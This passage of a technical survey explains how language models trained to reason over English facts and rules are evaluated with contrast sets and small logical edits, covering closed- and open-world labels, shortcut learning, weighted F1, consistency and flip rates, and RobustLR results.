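# Testing trained rule-base reasoners with small logical edits and contrast sets

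## Language models trained to reason from stated facts and rules

Deductive reasoning over a rule base means deciding whether a sentence follows from a short list of facts and if-then rules alone. Computer programs have long done this with formulas in a logical notation. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) were the first to show that a language model can learn to do it with English sentences. Their model took a paragraph of facts and rules and one further sentence as input, and answered True or False. It was right on about 99% of problems it had not seen before.

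Other groups got similar scores with other models and richer rules. Some also began changing single words in the rule bases to see whether the answers changed when they should. The right answer after such a change depends on what counts as following from the facts and rules, and researchers use two conventions for that.

### A small theory worked by hand

The facts and rules together make up a theory, and the sentence whose truth the model must judge is the statement. Here is a theory with three facts and three rules:

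- Fact 1: Erin is kind.
- Fact 2: Erin is cold.
- Fact 3: Gary is cold.
- Rule 1: If someone is kind and cold then they are quiet.
- Rule 2: If someone is quiet then they are smart.
- Rule 3: If someone is cold and not quiet then they are big.

The "if" part of a rule is its body and the "then" part is its head. Both consist of literals, which are simple claims ("Erin is kind") or their negations ("Erin is not kind").

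The statement "Erin is smart" is not among the facts, but it follows from the theory, so its label is True. Facts 1 and 2 satisfy the body of rule 1, with Erin as the "someone", so the head of that rule yields "Erin is quiet". That sentence satisfies the body of rule 2, which yields "Erin is smart". The proof applies two rules in a row, so it has depth 2. A statement that is already among the facts has depth 0.

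Fact 3 and rule 3 are irrelevant to this proof. Larger problems contain many irrelevant sentences. In the theories that Clark and colleagues used for their deepest questions, a proof typically needs one to six of the 15 to 20 sentences.

Forward inference applies every rule whose body holds, adds the heads of those rules to the list of known facts, and repeats until a round produces nothing new. A program that runs this procedure (a solver) can correctly label any statement about a small theory. The language model is trained on theories, statements and the solver's labels, and has to find some way of producing the labels without being given the procedure.

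The labels depend on what a few connecting words mean. "p and q" holds when both parts hold. "p or q" holds when at least one part does, including when both do, a case that everyday English often leaves out. "Not p" holds when p does not. "If p then q" is false only when p holds and q fails. When p fails, the rule is satisfied whether or not q holds, so it gives no information about q. The rule also doesn't imply p when q holds. For example, if a fourth fact said that Gary is smart, rule 2 would not imply that he is quiet, because he might be smart for some other reason.

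### Two conventions for statements without a proof

The theory does not prove the statement "Gary is smart", because rule 2 requires Gary to be quiet and rule 1 requires him to be kind, which no sentence in the theory establishes. It does not prove "Gary is not smart" either.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the theory doesn't prove is false, so every statement is labeled True or False. People read a train timetable this way when they assume there is no 9:40 train because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, the theory may be incomplete, and there are three labels. A statement is True if the theory proves it, False if the theory proves its negation, and Unknown if the theory proves neither. For example, if the theory proves neither "Gary is smart" nor its negation, the statement is False under the closed-world assumption and Unknown under the open-world assumption.

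The choice between closed-world and open-world labels also changes what "not" means inside a rule. Under rule 3, people who are cold and not quiet are big. The closed-world convention uses negation as failure, so "not quiet" means "there is no proof of quiet". There is no proof that Gary is quiet, so rule 3 applies to him and "Gary is big" is True. With open-world labels, "Gary is not quiet" must be stated as a fact or derived from a rule. It is neither, so rule 3 does not apply and "Gary is big" is Unknown.

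| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is smart | True | True |
| Erin is not smart | False | False |
| Gary is smart | False | Unknown |
| Gary is not smart | True | Unknown |
| Gary is big | True | Unknown |

Negation as failure can give odd results in English. Clark and colleagues note that their own system, given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", concludes that the car is not working, because nothing proves that the car has gas. Most people given only this rule would say they cannot tell whether the car is working.

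The same edit can also affect labels differently under the two conventions. Suppose someone adds the fact "Gary is kind". Under either convention, rules 1 and 2 now make Gary quiet and smart. But under the closed-world convention, rule 3 no longer applies to him, so "Gary is big" changes from True to False. Under the open-world convention, a new sentence can change an Unknown statement to True or False, but every earlier proof remains valid. Working out the correct label after an edit therefore requires knowing which convention the test uses.

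Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker dataset uses closed-world labels, while its successor, ProofWriter, has closed-world and open-world versions. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a model to write a proof with each answer. The model labelled 99.6% of statements correctly in the closed-world version and 99.7% in the open-world one. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), a benchmark of edited theories, uses the labels True, False and Unknown.

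Scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because a blind guess is right half the time with two balanced labels and a third of the time with three. The datasets are still used as tests. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems of gradually increasing difficulty to pick the next step of a proof without writing out intermediate steps. On open-world ProofWriter, one of these models scored 14.3 points higher than a copy trained with the same amount of computation but without the gradual increase.

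### How RuleTaker makes its problems

A program generates the main RuleTaker problems by drawing random theories of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Half of the theories give attributes to people ("Alan is blue"). The other half also contain relations between animals ("The cat chases the dog"). Within each half, one version uses negation and the other does not. Each theory uses only a handful of names and attributes, because with a large vocabulary the conclusion of one rule would seldom match a condition of another, and few chains of inference would form.

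A solver then derives everything that follows from the theory, with negation as failure. The program discards theories that contradict themselves, theories that are too shallow for the dataset being built, and theories with circular negation, in which a claim depends on its own absence and so has no settled truth value. Tafjord and colleagues later found that a bug had let a few circular theories through, and that some rules used "not" in ways the formal semantics does not allow. They regenerated the theories for ProofWriter.

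The program then chooses statements. For each depth up to the dataset's limit, it takes one derived conclusion as a True statement and negates a conclusion of the same depth to get a False one. It adds an equal number of statements built from claims that have no proof, leaving half unchanged with the label False and adding "not" to the other half, which are labelled True. A theory with proofs up to depth d gives up to 4(d + 1) statements, so twelve at depth 2, with True and False in equal numbers. In a theory without negation, half of the statements with "not" are True and half are False, so a model cannot work out the label from that word alone.

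Finally, templates turn the formulas into English sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind" and "All rough people are green". Clark and colleagues also had crowdworkers rewrite some theories in freer language. The five datasets have maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and each has 100,000 examples. The test portion, a fifth of each dataset, shares no theory with the training portion.

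RuleTaker's rules can contain AND and NOT, but never OR. Each rule has a body of one or more conditions joined by "and", and a head that states a single conclusion. Two rules can share a head, so a theory can still reach the same conclusion in two ways and loses little expressive power without OR. But a model trained on these theories gets no examples of the word "or". Clark and colleagues left rules with an "or" in the head for later work. Sanyal and colleagues include OR in their training sets, but only in the body, because a head such as "Gary is kind or tall" would not settle which of the two holds.

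### What the trained models scored

Clark and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa-large, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, in a version with extra training on reading-comprehension questions. They fine-tuned one copy on each dataset. The model takes the whole theory followed by the statement and outputs a single number, which counts as True if it is above zero and as False otherwise. It outputs no intermediate conclusions, so if it chains rules together, it must do so in one pass through the network.

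Each copy scored between 99.2% and 100% on held-out problems from its own dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the deepest dataset's test problems, by question depth and the greatest depth in the model's training data.

| Depth of question | Trained to 0 | Trained to 1 | Trained to 2 | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
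| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The column for depth 3 is the best evidence in the paper that the model learned something general. That copy was trained only on questions of up to three steps, yet it answered 98.8% of four-step and 97.6% of five-step questions correctly. A model that had only memorized short patterns would not be expected to do this. The copy trained to depth 2 did far worse on questions deeper than its training, scoring 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5.

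*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes RuleTaker and ProofWriter as shallow, with depths of up to five steps, and reports that language models fail on simple unbranching chains of more than ten steps.

Clark and colleagues also checked whether the problems were too easy. DECOMP, a much simpler neural network trained on the depth-3 dataset, scored only 57.8% on that dataset's test problems, where guessing gives 50%, so RoBERTa was not relying on something any network could learn. To test the role of pretraining, they systematically replaced every word in the dataset with a random one and trained RoBERTa on the result. Its score fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. Familiarity with English evidently made the task easier to learn, which is consistent with RoBERTa having learned logic but does not establish it.

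### Two explanations for a near-perfect score

Clark and colleagues claimed only that a language model can reliably reproduce the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner. They left open whether the model was "reasoning", and what that word would mean for a neural network.

The first column of the table shows one reason the caution was justified. The copy trained only on depth-0 questions, which need only a lookup, got 100% on its own test set. According to Clark and colleagues, it had learned to call every fact false unless the theory stated it outright. This is a shortcut, a decision rule that fits the training problems but is not the logic they were meant to teach. On four-step questions, most of which ask about facts that the theory does prove, the same copy was right 10.2% of the time.

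Other shortcuts are harder to spot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied theories without negation and found that the number of rules in a theory helps predict the label. An extra rule can create a new proof but can never remove one, so even in a well-designed dataset, statements about theories with many rules are more often True. In one of their randomly generated datasets, True answers clearly outnumbered False ones once a theory had more than 40 rules.

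Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on that dataset, and it answered 95.5% of new six-step problems correctly. They then generated problems with the same form and logic by fixing the truth values first and choosing facts and rules to match. The same model answered only 57.3% of the six-step problems in this second set correctly.

Training on richer rules still leaves it unclear why a model scores well. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on theories with negation and, in some training sets, with AND and OR as well. It scored 1.00 out of a possible 1 on held-out problems. They thought the model had either fully learned the logic or learned a set of shortcuts, and considered the first unlikely.

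A problem on which logic and the shortcut give different answers can separate the two explanations, and a very small edit is often enough to make one. More held-out problems from the same generator will not separate them, because any regularity the generator leaves in the training problems is also in the test problems, and a model that relies on it keeps scoring well. In the theory about Erin and Gary, suppose rule 1 is changed from "kind and cold" to "kind and round". "Erin is smart" no longer follows, although the number of facts, the number of rules and nearly every word stay the same. A model that tracks the proof will change its answer, while one that relies only on the number of rules will not.

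## How an edited rule base tests a reasoner

Comparing two nearly identical examples, like the theories with "kind and cold" and "kind and round", is an old practice in linguistics. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a general method for testing language models, and Sanyal and colleagues later adapted that method to rule bases.

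### Contrast sets and the gaps they fill

The method starts from an ordinary test example, the pivot. For a rule base, the pivot is a base theory together with a statement. Many other inputs lie near it, and each has a correct label of its own. The local decision boundary is this whole neighborhood, labels included. For a pivot x, a distance measure d and a small distance ε, it is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

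where y′ is the correct label of the input x′. A contrast set is any sample from the neighborhood, and testers usually pick inputs whose labels differ from the pivot's. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every member correctly, the pivot included. English text has no agreed distance measure, so Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which edits were small.

The case for contrast sets rests on what their proponents call systematic gaps in datasets. If all possible inputs were points on a sheet of paper, a winding line would separate the True ones from the False ones. Only a model that had learned the winding line would score well on a dataset that covered the whole sheet. Real datasets leave parts of the sheet empty, and a straight line through the empty parts may separate all the collected examples. The test examples have the same gaps, so a model that learned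 the straight line scores well on them too. A contrast set adds points close to an existing one, on both sides of the winding line, and the straight line misclassifies some of them.

SNLI, for instance, is a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does, so a model can learn to rule out "follows" whenever a pair contains one of them.

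If the way examples are collected introduces a bias, collecting more of them in the same way does not remove it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a word that should occur equally often with two labels. If an annotator discards a fraction r of the examples in which the word occurs with the first label, the second label's share of the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r). At r = 0.5 the share is two thirds, regardless of the size of the dataset. RuleTaker's main problems have no annotators, but a random generator can leave similar regularities, such as the link between the number of rules and the label.

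For the 2020 paper, experts edited test examples from ten language datasets by hand, without looking at any model's answers. Models that were then at or near the state of the art scored lower on the edited examples in every dataset. The drop ranged from 4.6 points, on a dataset of arguments for and against claims, to 25.7 points, on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%.

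The edited examples may have been harder, but that can account for only part of the drop in the models' scores. The researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only examples written by others. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

### Four kinds of changed problem

Here is a shorter version of the theory about Erin, with open-world labels:

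- Erin is kind.
- Erin is cold.
- If someone is kind and cold then they are quiet.
- If someone is quiet then they are smart.

The statement "Erin is smart" is True. The table changes only the last rule.

| Kind of change | New last rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-changing edit | If someone is quiet and round then they are smart. | Unknown |
| Equivalence rewrite | If someone is not smart then they are not quiet. | True |
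| Paraphrase | Quiet people are smart. | True |
| Adversarial example | Any version that a particular model gets wrong | Varies |

The label-changing edit adds a condition that nothing in the theory establishes, so a model has to change its answer. The equivalence rewrite, here a contraposition, changes the rule's logical form but keeps it true in exactly the same cases. Erin is quiet, so she cannot be someone who is not smart, and the answer should stay True. A paraphrase keeps the logical form and changes only the English. Sanyal and colleagues consider equivalence rewrites more demanding than paraphrases because the model has to recognize that two different structures mean the same thing.

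An edit can preserve the label of one statement without being an equivalence rewrite, which preserves the label of every statement. Changing the last rule to begin "If someone is quiet or round" leaves "Erin is smart" True. But the new rule also makes round people smart, so a statement about somebody round might get a different label.

The last row of the table contains no sentence because a sentence is adversarial only in relation to a particular model. An adversarial search tries many changes on one model and keeps those it fails on. Gardner and colleagues describe this as nearly the opposite of their method. The search typically looks for inputs that change the model's answer but not the correct one, whereas most of their edits change the correct answer, and they choose those edits without using a model. Keeping only the failures also affects how to read a failure rate. If a search tries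 50 paraphrases and keeps the only one the model misses, the model fails on 100% of the published examples but 2% of those tried.

A fair test needs both label-changing and label-preserving edits, because a model that ignores every edit still passes the label-preserving ones if it originally answered correctly. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) scores the two kinds of mistake separately, counting only problems that the model first got right. Inertia is the share of label-changing edits after which the model keeps its old answer. Over-flip is the share of label-preserving edits after which it changes its answer. On 30 problems, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B had an inertia of 60% and no over-flips. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B also had no over-flips, but it answered "Uncertain" after every edit. Thirty problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but they show that a low over-flip rate alone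 is weak evidence of good reasoning.

### Labeling the edited versions

Replacing a word in a theory with a synonym can change what the theory proves. Many tests of language models assume that such a swap preserves the correct answer, which is usually safe for film reviews. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the fact "Mark is smart" and the rules "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice" prove that John is nice. If the fact becomes "Mark is intelligent", it no longer matches the body of the first rule, and the proof fails.

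They also measured how much the assumption distorts results by running two standard synonym-swapping attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, on a model fine-tuned on RuleTaker. With the old labels, the attacks appeared to succeed 81% and 84% of the time. When a solver recomputed the label after each swap, the success rates fell to 22% and 10%. In most of the apparent failures, the model's changed answer matched the solver's new label.

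Some of that fall is open to dispute because the solver treats "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated symbols, which few readers of English would do. A model that still concludes that John is nice is wrong under RuleTaker's rules, even though the inference is reasonable given what the words ordinarily mean.

Gardner and colleagues recommended writing label-changing edits by hand. They argued that a program that moves examples across the decision boundary would usually have to include a model that can already do the task. This objection is reasonable for film reviews, but for rule bases, the solver that labeled the training problems can already do the task. An editing program can change the formulas, run the solver again to get the new label, and turn the edited formulas into English with the same templates.

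Tests can be much larger when the labels follow from the form of the edit. For most of the ten datasets, the experts needed one to three minutes per example, and no contrast collection had more than about 1,000 examples. RobustLR, whose labels follow from the form of the edit, has six test sets of 20,000 examples each.

A solver's label is correct for the English text only if the text and the formulas agree, which is easy to ensure with template sentences. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, used the logical forms of 11,376 ProofWriter questions labeled True or False to rederive the answers, and every answer matched its label. Problems in freer English require translation. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed operators such as "and" or "not" in the symbolic form of a problem, had a solver check the effect on the answer, and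 then had a language model revise the English sentence to fit. People who checked a sample found few errors, but the researchers warn that the language model's revisions can introduce mistakes, particularly with complex formulas.

The solver also has to use the intended logic. After the contraposition in the table, "Erin is smart" still follows in classical logic. A solver that only runs rules forward from known facts would not derive it, because no fact matches the rule body "not smart", so the label would change from True to Unknown.

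Where the edit is made also matters. Juran and colleagues found that 85–90% of the facts in ProofWriter theories are never used. An edit to a randomly chosen fact would therefore rarely affect the answer, and a model that ignored edits would look robust. Sanyal and colleagues avoid this by editing only rules in the statement's proof.

Breaking one proof changes the label only if the theory contains no other proof of the same conclusion. Other proofs are rare in ProofWriter. In a sample of 300 depth-5 questions, the smallest proof had on average 5.05 steps, of which 4.74 appeared in every possible proof.

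### Accuracy and weighted F1

The next table lists five versions of the small theory, each with the correct label for "Erin is smart" and the answers of two imaginary models.

| Version | Correct label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | True | True | True |
| Last rule has "quiet or round" | True | True | True |
| Last rule has "quiet and round" | Unknown | True | True |
| Last rule ends "they are not smart" | False | False | True |
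| "Erin is cold" deleted | Unknown | Unknown | True |

Accuracy is the share of versions with a correct answer: 80% for model A and 40% for model B.

Sanyal and colleagues report weighted F1 instead. For a single label,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of versions to which the model correctly gives the label, FP the number to which it gives the label wrongly, and FN the number that should have the label but get another. Model A's F1 is 0.80 for True, 0.67 for Unknown and 1 for False. The weighted version, as scikit-learn's *f1_score* defines it, averages these values in proportion to how many versions really have each label. Model A gets (2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.67 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.79. Model B has an F1 of 0.57 for True and 0 for the other two labels, which gives 0.23.

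Sanyal and colleagues compute this score for each base theory together with its edited versions, then average over theories. Weighted F1 can differ from accuracy, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the answers were right, as Model B's result shows. In a group with mixed labels, the score drops well below accuracy when a model repeats one answer. When all versions have the same label, as in equivalence rewrites, the score can be higher than accuracy. For example, one right answer out of two scores 0.67.

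### Consistency

Consistency is the share of groups in which a model answers every version correctly. Neither model A nor model B is consistent on the group above, although one makes a single mistake and the other makes three.

Consistency is a strict measure because a model must get every version in a group right. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently on each of five versions, is consistent on about 77% of groups (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). With two versions per group, the figure would be about 90%. Consistency scores from tests with different group sizes are therefore not comparable.

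A gap between accuracy and consistency is also not evidence of a defect beyond the mistakes themselves. With 95% accuracy and five versions per group, consistency can range from 75%, when every mistake falls in a different group, to 95%, when the mistakes fill whole groups. Comparing the observed consistency with the level expected if mistakes were independent is more informative.

Five of the ten datasets from 2020 have exactly one edited example per pivot, which makes it easy to calculate the consistency that independent mistakes would give. Consistency here is the share of pairs in which the model gets both examples right. On one of the five, a set of film reviews, the model was right on 93.8% of the original test examples and 84.2% of the edited ones. Independent mistakes would give a consistency of 79%, and the actual figure was 77.8%. Another of the five tests a parser, a program that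 works out which words in a sentence belong together. In the original sentence, the talks are with US commanders, so the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited sentence, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded".

The parser was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its mistakes were independent, consistency would be about 30%, but it was 17.3%. When the parser got one sentence of a pair right, it tended to get the other wrong, as happens when it gives the same answer to both sentences but the correct answer changes. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser mostly followed a built-in preference for one of the two words.

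Mistakes can also cluster on particular items. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) used legal documents to test each system on 30 items under 12 conditions. Accuracy was 79.4% for a system called Jev and 79.2% for the language model Qwen-3.5-9B. Jev was right under all 12 conditions on 23 items and Qwen on 18. If mistakes had been independent across conditions, each system would have done this on about two items. Jev gave the same answer under all 12 conditions on 28 items, but five of these don't count as consistent in this sense because the answer was wrong.

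### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of problems on which an edit turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If G is the number of gains, L the number of losses and N the number of problems, then

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N, and flip rate = (G + L) / N.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. After each problem is edited, the model gets six of those 80 wrong and six of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, and its flip rate is 12%.

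Thatikonda and colleagues found this pattern with label-preserving edits. On FOLIO, a benchmark of first-order logic problems, the language model Gemma3-27B scored 81.2% before the edits and 82.1% after one edit, yet its answers flipped on 16.2% of the edited problems. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 117 problems, 68 of them edited, in which six answers became correct and five became incorrect.

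Gains and losses balance surprisingly often, even though a good model has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers an explanation from a different setting, where models were compressed by storing their weights less precisely. The models had been less sure of their wrong answers, and these changed more often. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right on questions with four options, and always becomes right when there are only two labels.

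General-purpose language models may flip some answers for reasons unrelated to the edit. They often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model is right on each attempt with probability 0.9, asking every question twice without any edit produces a flip rate of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A fine-tuned reasoner like Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa does not have this problem because it outputs one number for each input.

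Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how to correct for chance variation in scores on single questions. They asked each benchmark question 20 times with long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before it and 20 times without. They estimated the chance variation from the runs without pseudo-words and subtracted it. On one benchmark, gpt-4.1's overall accuracy did not change at all, but its success rate on single questions still moved by an average of 4.3 points after the correction.

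In other cases, chance variation explains most of the changed answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested the effect of reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. For closed models, reordering changed the answers about as often as repeating the question did, with gpt-6-luna the only clear exception. The flip rate in that paper counts changed answers whether or not they were right, so it differs from the flip rate defined here.

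### The limits of a passed test

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model departs from the correct decision boundary near the pivot, but a full set of right answers does not show that it follows the boundary, because the set only samples the neighborhood. Adding another version to a group can lower the consistency score but never raise it, so any measured score is an upper bound on the model's consistency over the whole neighborhood.

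Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a common check for shortcuts in datasets can miss them. The check trains a model on only part of each input, and if that model fails, people take the dataset to be sound. They built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence, where the label could be worked out only from the two code words together. A model given one sentence could do no better than guess, even though the full pair allowed a perfect score from the code words alone.

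They added that anyone who could write down every test a model must pass would already have a rule-based system that solves the task. Such a system exists for rule bases and can label any edited version. The obstacle is the number of versions, since deleting sentences alone can produce more than a million different theories from a theory of 20 sentences.

Testers also have to interpret failures carefully. Gardner and colleagues advise keeping edits within what the original dataset was meant to test. A model trained on RuleTaker has never seen a rule containing "or", so it may get "quiet or round" wrong only because it did not learn the word. To separate this from a failure to learn the logic, a tester has to train models on rules with the relevant operators first.

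## Adding AND, OR and NOT to a rule

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on theories containing AND, OR and NOT, then tested them on problems in which small edits add these operators to a rule. Each of these models scored at least 0.92 on held-out problems but averaged no more than 0.61 on the edited ones.

### How RobustLR edits a rule

The editing program starts from a theory that proves or disproves the statement. It picks one rule from the proof and uses "and" or "or" to join a new literal to the rule's body. This literal is neither a fact nor a conclusion of the theory. In some versions the program also adds the literal, or its negation, to the facts. In others it negates the head of the rule.

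Here is a base theory of the smallest possible size:

- Erin is kind.
- If Erin is kind then she is smart.

The statement "Erin is smart" is True, and the new literal is "Erin is round". RobustLR's rules name individuals instead of using "someone", and its literals can also describe family relations, such as "Mary is the daughter of Gary". The first table covers adding AND.

| Rule | Facts about Erin | "Erin is smart" |
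|---|---|---|
| If Erin is kind then she is smart. | kind | True |
| If Erin is kind and round then she is smart. | kind | Unknown |
| If Erin is kind and round then she is smart. | kind, round | True |
| If Erin is kind and round then she is smart. | kind, not round | Unknown |
| If Erin is kind and round then she is not smart. | kind | Unknown |
| If Erin is kind and round then she is not smart. | kind, round | False |
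| If Erin is kind and round then she is not smart. | kind, not round | Unknown |

Adding "and round" to the rule breaks the proof, because nothing in the theory establishes that Erin is round. Adding the fact "Erin is round" restores it. Adding "Erin is not round" instead prevents the rule from applying, which gives no information about its head, so the label is Unknown rather than False. The last three rows repeat the same facts with a negated head. The rule again applies only when Erin is both kind and round, and then makes the statement False.

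The second table adds OR.

| Rule | Facts about Erin | "Erin is smart" |
|---|---|---|
| If Erin is kind then she is smart. | kind | True |
| If Erin is kind or round then she is smart. | kind | True |
| If Erin is kind or round then she is smart. | kind, round | True |
| If Erin is kind or round then she is smart. | not kind, not round | Unknown |
| If Erin is kind or round then she is not smart. | kind | False |
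| If Erin is kind or round then she is not smart. | kind, round | False |
| If Erin is kind or round then she is not smart. | not kind, not round | Unknown |

An "or" rule needs only one satisfied condition, so it applies as long as Erin is kind, whether or not she is round. To stop it from applying, the program has to replace "Erin is kind" with "Erin is not kind" and state that she is not round. The statement is then Unknown whichever head the rule has.

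The third table has no new literal. The program negates the head, the body or both.

| Rule | Facts about Erin | "Erin is smart" |
|---|---|---|
| If Erin is kind then she is smart. | kind | True |
| If Erin is kind then she is not smart. | kind | False |
| If Erin is not kind then she is smart. | kind | Unknown |
| If Erin is not kind then she is not smart. | kind | Unknown |

A negated head turns the proof of the statement into a proof of its negation. A negated body stops the rule from applying, because Erin is kind. It would be a mistake to conclude from the third row that Erin is not smart, or from the fourth that she is. Under the closed-world assumption, every Unknown in the three tables would become False, and the test could no longer distinguish a rule that disproves the statement from a rule that does not apply.

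If the base statement is False, the head starts out negated, and True and False swap in all the tables. The paper's tables for this case contain misprints. The base rows for OR and NOT show the label False next to a rule that would prove the statement.

### Training on the operators first

Sanyal and colleagues made four training sets, each with 50,000 training examples and another 10,000 held-out test problems:

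- NOT has negation in facts and rules, but each rule has a single condition and a single conclusion.
- AND+NOT also has rules that join literals with "and".
- OR+NOT has "or" instead.
- All has the three operators together.

Every set includes negation because without it no statement could be False.

Their generator assigns truth values before it writes any rules, like the second method of Zhang and colleagues. It draws 10 to 30 literals, arranges them in layers and gives each a random truth value. It then builds rules that lead from one or two literals in one layer to a literal with the same truth value in the next. Sanyal and colleagues also kept the labels balanced within each theory and discarded theories with too many or too few Unknown statements. They found no significant link between the label and the number of facts, rules or negations, so a model trained on this data has little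 to gain from counting rules.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and three sizes of T5, a pretrained language model that writes its answer as text. The three sizes were T5-3B (about 3 billion parameters), T5-11B (about 11 billion) and the smaller T5-Large. Because T5-11B takes so much computation to train, they trained it only on the All set, for two passes. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model. They gave it three solved examples in its prompt and tested it on 500 problems from each test set instead of the full 20,000.

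### Scores on the edited theories

The table gives the results for models trained on All, along with GPT-3. The contrast scores are weighted F1.

| Model | Held-out problems | AND edits | OR edits | NOT edits | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
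| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, prompted | – | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The OR edits are the only ones on which RoBERTa clearly beats a program that answers Unknown to everything. Such a program would score 0.42 on the AND edits, 0.13 on the OR edits and 0.33 on the NOT edits, because of how many versions have that label. Unlike this program, RoBERTa scores 1.00 on the unedited theories but gets most of the Unknown versions wrong.

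Larger models do better on the edits, and most of the gain comes between T5-Large and T5-3B. Ranking the models by held-out score almost reverses this order. RoBERTa and T5-Large fit the training distribution best but do worst on the edits, so held-out score is a poor basis for choosing among these four models. T5-11B might have scored higher with longer training, but its score is still well below the 0.88 that graduate students averaged on a small sample.

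GPT-3's result is hard to interpret. The prompt asked whether the statement was true and ended with "Yes or no?", but "Maybe" was the answer that counted as Unknown. Sanyal and colleagues had tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best on the test sets, and using ten solved examples instead of three didn't improve the result. They attribute the low score to the difference between GPT-3's training text and their synthetic problems. But offering only two answers in the question may also make a model less likely to give a third.

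A network with RoBERTa's architecture, trained on All from random starting weights, scored 0.10, 0.21 and 0.10. If half of the base theories are True and half False, a program that always answers True would score about 0.08, 0.19 and 0.10, so this network learned almost nothing that helps with the edits.

### Which operator is hardest

Sanyal and colleagues break down the scores by the operators each edit introduces, again for models trained on All. They conclude that negation is the hardest operator to learn and that conjunction is harder than disjunction. They suggest that conjunction is harder because it is stricter, requiring every part to hold.

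| Edit | RoBERTa-large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–0.94 |
| OR | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| OR with negation | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AND | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| AND with negation | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Negation alone | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The ranking is real, but the rows also differ in how often the edits change the label. Both versions that only add OR keep the base theory's label, so a model that ignored the words "or round" would get them right. One of the two versions that only add AND changes the label, as do all three versions that only add negation. The scores therefore fall as the share of label-changing edits rises, and the table cannot separate difficulty with an operator from a tendency to keep the original answer. The ranking also depends on the mix of labels. When Sanyal and colleagues removed Unknown from both training and testing, RoBERTa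 scored highest on the NOT edits.

Whether AND or OR is harder also depends on the training data. An earlier draft by Sanyal and colleagues used the same AND and OR edits but different training sets. In that draft, RoBERTa scored 0.74 on AND and 0.55 on OR after training on all three operators, and the draft concluded that disjunction and negation are hard for models. Negation was hardest in both versions of the paper, so that finding is firmer, though the same doubt about labels applies.

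### Matched operators, distractors and more data

Training on the operator that an edit introduces usually helps. The table shows this for RoBERTa, where the effect is largest, and for T5-3B, where it is weaker.

| Training set | RoBERTa: AND | RoBERTa: OR | RoBERTa: NOT | T5-3B: AND | T5-3B: OR | T5-3B: NOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AND+NOT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
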